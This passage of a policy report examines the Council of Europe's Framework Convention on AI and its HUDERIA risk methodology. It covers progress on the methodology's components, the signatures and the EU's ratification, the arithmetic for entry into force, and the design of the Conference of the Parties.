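| 3. Procurement | Discussion paper | Working group meetings in June and September |
| 4. Interoperability | Debate on what the term should mean | Working group meeting in June |
| 5. Templates and workflow | Postponed | Discussion once the other parts have advanced |
| Online tool | Proposal, which members welcomed | None with a date |

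The component on stakeholder engagement was the furthest along. Members wanted it to pay more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly, and some thought the draft should focus more on what is distinctive about AI. Work on the online tool has been slow. The Turing Institute's team presented a possible web interface in November 2024, the Secretariat proposed a feasibility study a year later, and the tool was still described as "potential" in April 2026.

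The plenary of 21–23 October was due to settle the component on roles and responsibilities. In mid-November the Council of Europe's calendar listed the meeting without results, so the component's adoption remains unconfirmed. The report on the April plenary took more than seven weeks to appear, and at that pace the October report would come out in mid-December. The calendar doesn't list the second meeting on procurement, planned for September, so that meeting may have been postponed. The next plenary is in April 2027.

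For now, the benefits agency from the earlier example could work through the COBRA checklists but would have only the Methodology's general guidance for the rest. If it bought its classifier from a company, it would have to work out for itself which test results to demand in the contract and who must act when error rates rise. Without a common template, its file might also differ so much from another agency's that an auditor would struggle to compare them.

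The five components may leave some gaps even when they are finished. Users have the most discretion when scoring severity and ranking harms, and the Ukrainian companies asked for examples of this work, but it does not appear in any of the components' titles. The templates could still cover it, but the CDNET has put those last. The companies' request for help with the AI Act fits better under interoperability, although in April members were still discussing what "interoperability" should mean in that component.

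### The internal evaluation

The Directorate of Internal Oversight, which audits and evaluates the Council of Europe's activities, could provide an independent judgement of this work. It had begun evaluating the organisation's work on AI by June 2025, when it advertised for three providers of outside expertise, according to the Council of Europe's *News* page. The evaluation covers the Framework Convention, HUDERIA, other standards on AI, and training.

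In early November 2026, sixteen months later, the Council of Europe still listed the evaluation as ongoing, so there are no published findings on the CAI or HUDERIA. The Directorate's evaluation of a different programme, the Action Plan for Azerbaijan, gives some idea of what the Directorate might look for. Its evaluators found good reporting on activities but underdeveloped methods for tracking longer-term change. The public record on HUDERIA has the same weakness. It gives dates, topics and some attendance figures for the courses, but almost nothing on what participants did afterwards.

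## Bringing the treaty into force and preparing the Conference of the Parties

Governments can use HUDERIA whether or not they join the Framework Convention, but the Conference of the Parties cannot exist until the treaty is in force. As of early December 2026, the treaty appears to be four ratifications short. The only ratification so far is the EU's, on 15 May 2026.

### From signature to ratification

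The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council's 46 member states, the EU and the non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign. A government that signs shows it intends to join. It then needs domestic approval, usually through a vote in parliament and often with new legislation. Finally, it gives the Council's Secretary General an instrument of ratification, the formal document accepting the treaty.

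Countries that did not take part in the negotiations cannot join until the treaty is in force. The Committee of Ministers can then invite them, but only if every existing Party agrees. This probably applies to Egypt and the Republic of Korea, which told the CDNET in April 2026 that they regard the treaty as a valuable reference, and to Cameroon, Ghana and Ecuador, which became observers in the CAI after the negotiations ended.

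A government that ratifies cannot opt out of individual articles. The only reservation available is for federal states, which may adapt their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional government, as long as the treaty applies to the central government. The United States, Canada and Switzerland did not use it when signing but could do so when they ratify.

### The declarations on private companies

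Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will address the risks from private companies that do not act for public authorities. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and its rules on remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". The benefits agency from the earlier example falls under the treaty either way. If a private insurer bought the same classifier to sort its customers' claims, its duties would depend on the option its government had chosen.

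The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page reproduces the three declarations made so far. In the simplest, from September 2024, Norway says it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors and mentions no exceptions.

When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it too would apply Chapters II to VI, but "through the implementation of" its AI Act, and that other EU law may also contribute. The AI Act places most of its duties on systems classed as high-risk, while the treaty covers any system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the insurer's classifier fell outside the high-risk class, the EU might have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law, to show that it had met its commitment.

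Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration doesn't name any, so an insurer in Kyiv could not tell whether to expect a new law or something much lighter. The measures must conform with the treaty's purpose, which is a loose test. Ukraine also declared that the treaty will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until the government regains control there.

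The other 18 signatories have not made a declaration and can wait until they ratify to do so. A Party may amend its declaration at any time, so Ukraine could later commit itself to the full chapters, and Norway could drop its commitment to them.

### Signatures so far

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU. The count seems not to have changed by early December.

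| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | – | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | – | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | – | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | – | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | – | 16 |
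| 2 September 2025 | – | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | – | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | – | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | – | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | – | 21 |

None of the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed belongs to the EU. Of the 19 members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed, so there are few signatures left to collect in Europe unless EU countries sign separately.

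### The threshold for entry into force

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. At least three of the four ratifications still needed must therefore come from member states. Ratification by Canada, Japan, Uruguay and the United States would bring the total to five but would not bring the treaty into force, because none of them is a member state.

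If Norway, Moldova and Ukraine ratified over the winter and Canada made the fifth deposit on 10 March 2027, the three months would end on 10 June and the treaty would enter into force on 1 July. A deposit on any other day in March would give the same result, but one on 1 April would delay entry into force to 1 August. The same waiting period applies to governments that ratify later, so one that made its deposit on 20 September 2027 would become a Party on 1 January 2028.

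Some websites wrongly date the treaty's entry into force to November 2025. Werner (2024) announced in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that enough countries had ratified, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. None of the three had ratified, and France has not signed. In November 2025, the ministers' deputies were still instructing the CDNET to look after the treaty until it was in force. The treaty cannot be in force in December 2026 either, because even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October count, it would have entered into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest.

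### How the EU ratified

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, signed the treaty for the EU in Vilnius. Eunews quoted Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, as hoping that ratifications would follow quickly. The EU was the fastest of the 21 signatories to ratify, taking 20 months.

Nine of those months had passed when the European Commission's *Proposition de décision du Conseil relative à la conclusion* (2025) reached the Council of the EU in June 2025. The Council needed the European Parliament's consent to adopt the proposed decision, by which the EU would conclude the treaty. Szczepanski (2026), in *Council of Europe AI Convention*, reported that in late January 2026 two parliamentary committees recommended joining because they considered the treaty compatible with the AI Act and thought it would not change the Act's structure.

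The full Parliament agreed in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, clearing the way for the EU to ratify the treaty. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed a year and a half earlier. The EU told the CDNET in April that it expected to finish ratifying within about a month. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

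The EU's ratification affects its 27 member states without making them Parties, because under the EU's founding treaties, agreements the EU concludes also bind its members. A French or Polish authority will therefore have to comply with the treaty once it is in force, at least where the matter falls within the EU's powers. The EU's declaration on territory contains the same limit but doesn't list the fields it covers.

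Although the treaty lets EU countries ratify it themselves, EU law probably prevents them, because only the Union may conclude an agreement that would affect its common rules. According to a German-language document on the treaty published by the Austrian Parliament, the AI Act fully harmonises EU countries' rules on marketing and using AI systems. If the 27 EU countries don't ratify for this reason, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will have to come from the 19 outside the EU.

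### Where the other signatories stand

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the negotiations, has published the most detailed timetable. It wants to change its law before ratifying. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* page, the government planned to have a bill on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025* summarises a workshop that contributed to this work.

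The consultation on the binding rules has since slipped to spring 2027, according to a late October report in Swiss IT Magazine, *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The government also plans guidelines and voluntary commitments, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). After the consultation, Parliament must approve the treaty, and there may be a referendum, according to the law firm Lenz & Staehelin's summary, *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*. Swiss consultations normally last at least three months, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

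Less is public about the others. Moldova, Canada and Israel told the CDNET in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification and adapt their national frameworks, but the Council of Europe report on that meeting gives no dates. It also gives no update on ratification in Norway, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Japan or the United States, and no reasons for their delay. Norway and Ukraine have, however, made the declaration on private companies that ratification requires.

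The United States signed under President Biden, who left office four months later. Its ratification would add political weight but would not count toward the harder requirement, ratification by three Council of Europe member states. To meet that requirement, three countries such as Moldova, Norway and the United Kingdom have to finish their domestic procedures. The treaty could enter into force in 2027, but member states would have to move much faster, since none has ratified in more than two years.

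### What the Conference will do

The Conference will consist of representatives of the Parties. Article 23 requires them to consult periodically on how the treaty is working, including the effects of declarations such as Ukraine's. They can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, exchange information about new laws and technologies, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. They can also propose amendments, which take effect only after the Committee of Ministers approves them and every Party accepts them.

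The Secretary General convenes the Conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. The first meeting has no fixed date, but the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force, so in practice it must meet during that year. Because adoption requires consensus, San Marino would have the same veto over the rules as the EU if it were among the first five Parties.

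Each Party must send the Conference a report within two years of becoming a Party, and then periodically. The report must describe what the government has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The Conference decides the format and process for these reports.

If the treaty entered into force on 1 July 2027, the rules of procedure would be due by 1 July 2028 and the first reports by 1 July 2029. The process for the reports depends on the rules, so a Conference that used its full 12 months would leave governments only a year to prepare. If the Parties could not agree on rules, they would still have to report, but their actions would be hard to compare without a common format.

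The Conference's rules may also have to settle the EU's voting power. The treaty doesn't specify how many votes the EU gets, or how the Conference makes any decision other than adopting its rules. Parties outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the Conference, and each has to agree its contribution with the Committee of Ministers.

### What the committees have prepared

There is little sign that anyone has started on these questions. Esposito mentioned the Conference to the CAI in September 2024, but the reports on the three plenaries from May 2025 to April 2026 list no agenda item on it. In April 2026 the Secretariat did invite suggestions for marking the treaty's second anniversary.

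The CDNET's mandate partly explains the gap. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) describe the committee's role as "custodian" of the treaty as following and promoting signatures and ratifications. They do not mention rules of procedure or reporting, and none of the committee's eleven deliverables concerns the Conference. The title suggests a larger role than this, especially in French. The French report on the April plenary calls the CDNET the treaty's *dépositaire*, but the legal depositary is the Secretary General, who receives the instruments of ratification.

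Nearly a hundred activities were held between the CAI's last plenary and April 2026 to raise awareness of the treaty and encourage governments to sign and ratify it. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Armenia signed in that period, and North Macedonia and Albania followed soon after. It is hard to know how much the activities contributed. The one ratification resulted more from the EU's own procedure, which was under way by June 2025.

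The CDNET's plenary of 21–23 October 2026 may have taken up the Conference, but its results were still unpublished in mid-November.

There is reason to draft the rules before the treaty enters into force, although only the Parties can adopt them. Whoever joins will need a reporting format and an answer on the EU's votes, and the period between the last required ratification and entry into force can be as short as three months, which leaves little time to start from nothing. Nobody knows who the first five Parties will be, and a text drafted by 46 governments, 27 of which may never join in their own name, might not suit them, but a draft would not bind anyone.

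The CDNET's mandate also ends on 31 December 2027. Unless the last required ratification arrives by 31 August that year, the treaty will not be in force before the mandate ends, and the Committee of Ministers will have to extend the CDNET's role as custodian or give it to another body.

### Is a consultative body enough?

The obvious criticism of the Conference is that governments will be supervising themselves. Individuals cannot complain to the Conference, even if an agency has wrongly stopped their benefits. It cannot inspect or fine anyone, and its recommendations are not binding. It will rely mainly on reports from the governments it supervises. Other Council of Europe treaties provide for stronger supervision. Under the convention on violence against women, for example, an independent group of experts examines each Party and visits the country.

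The AI treaty leaves most supervision to national bodies. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial oversight mechanism with the powers, expertise and resources to do its work, and Article 14 requires an effective way for people to complain to the authorities. For a benefits claimant, these oversight bodies and complaint procedures matter more than a meeting in Strasbourg. But the national body oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so it will have little to enforce if its government has done little to put the treaty into practice.

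People in Council of Europe member states can also take a case to the European Court of Human Rights if an AI system has led to a violation of their rights under the European Convention. The weakness of the Conference therefore matters more for people in Canada or Japan, who do not have this option.

One argument for a consultative body is that it makes the treaty easier to join for countries outside Europe, which might refuse to let a European court or expert group judge them. This is plausible, but none of the five non-European signatories has ratified yet. A better argument is that the Conference can quickly recommend how the treaty applies to a new kind of AI system, without waiting for every Party to accept an amendment. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention has a similar arrangement, and its committee of Parties has issued guidance notes on techniques that became common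 only later.

A consultative Conference is therefore defensible, but its reporting system is weak. The treaty doesn't require governments to publish their reports, set how often they must report after the first time, or give outsiders a right to comment. The Conference could probably fix all these weaknesses in its rules of procedure, without amending the treaty, by publishing every report and inviting human rights institutions and civil society groups to respond. Any one of the first Parties could block such rules, which is a good reason to circulate a draft before they join.
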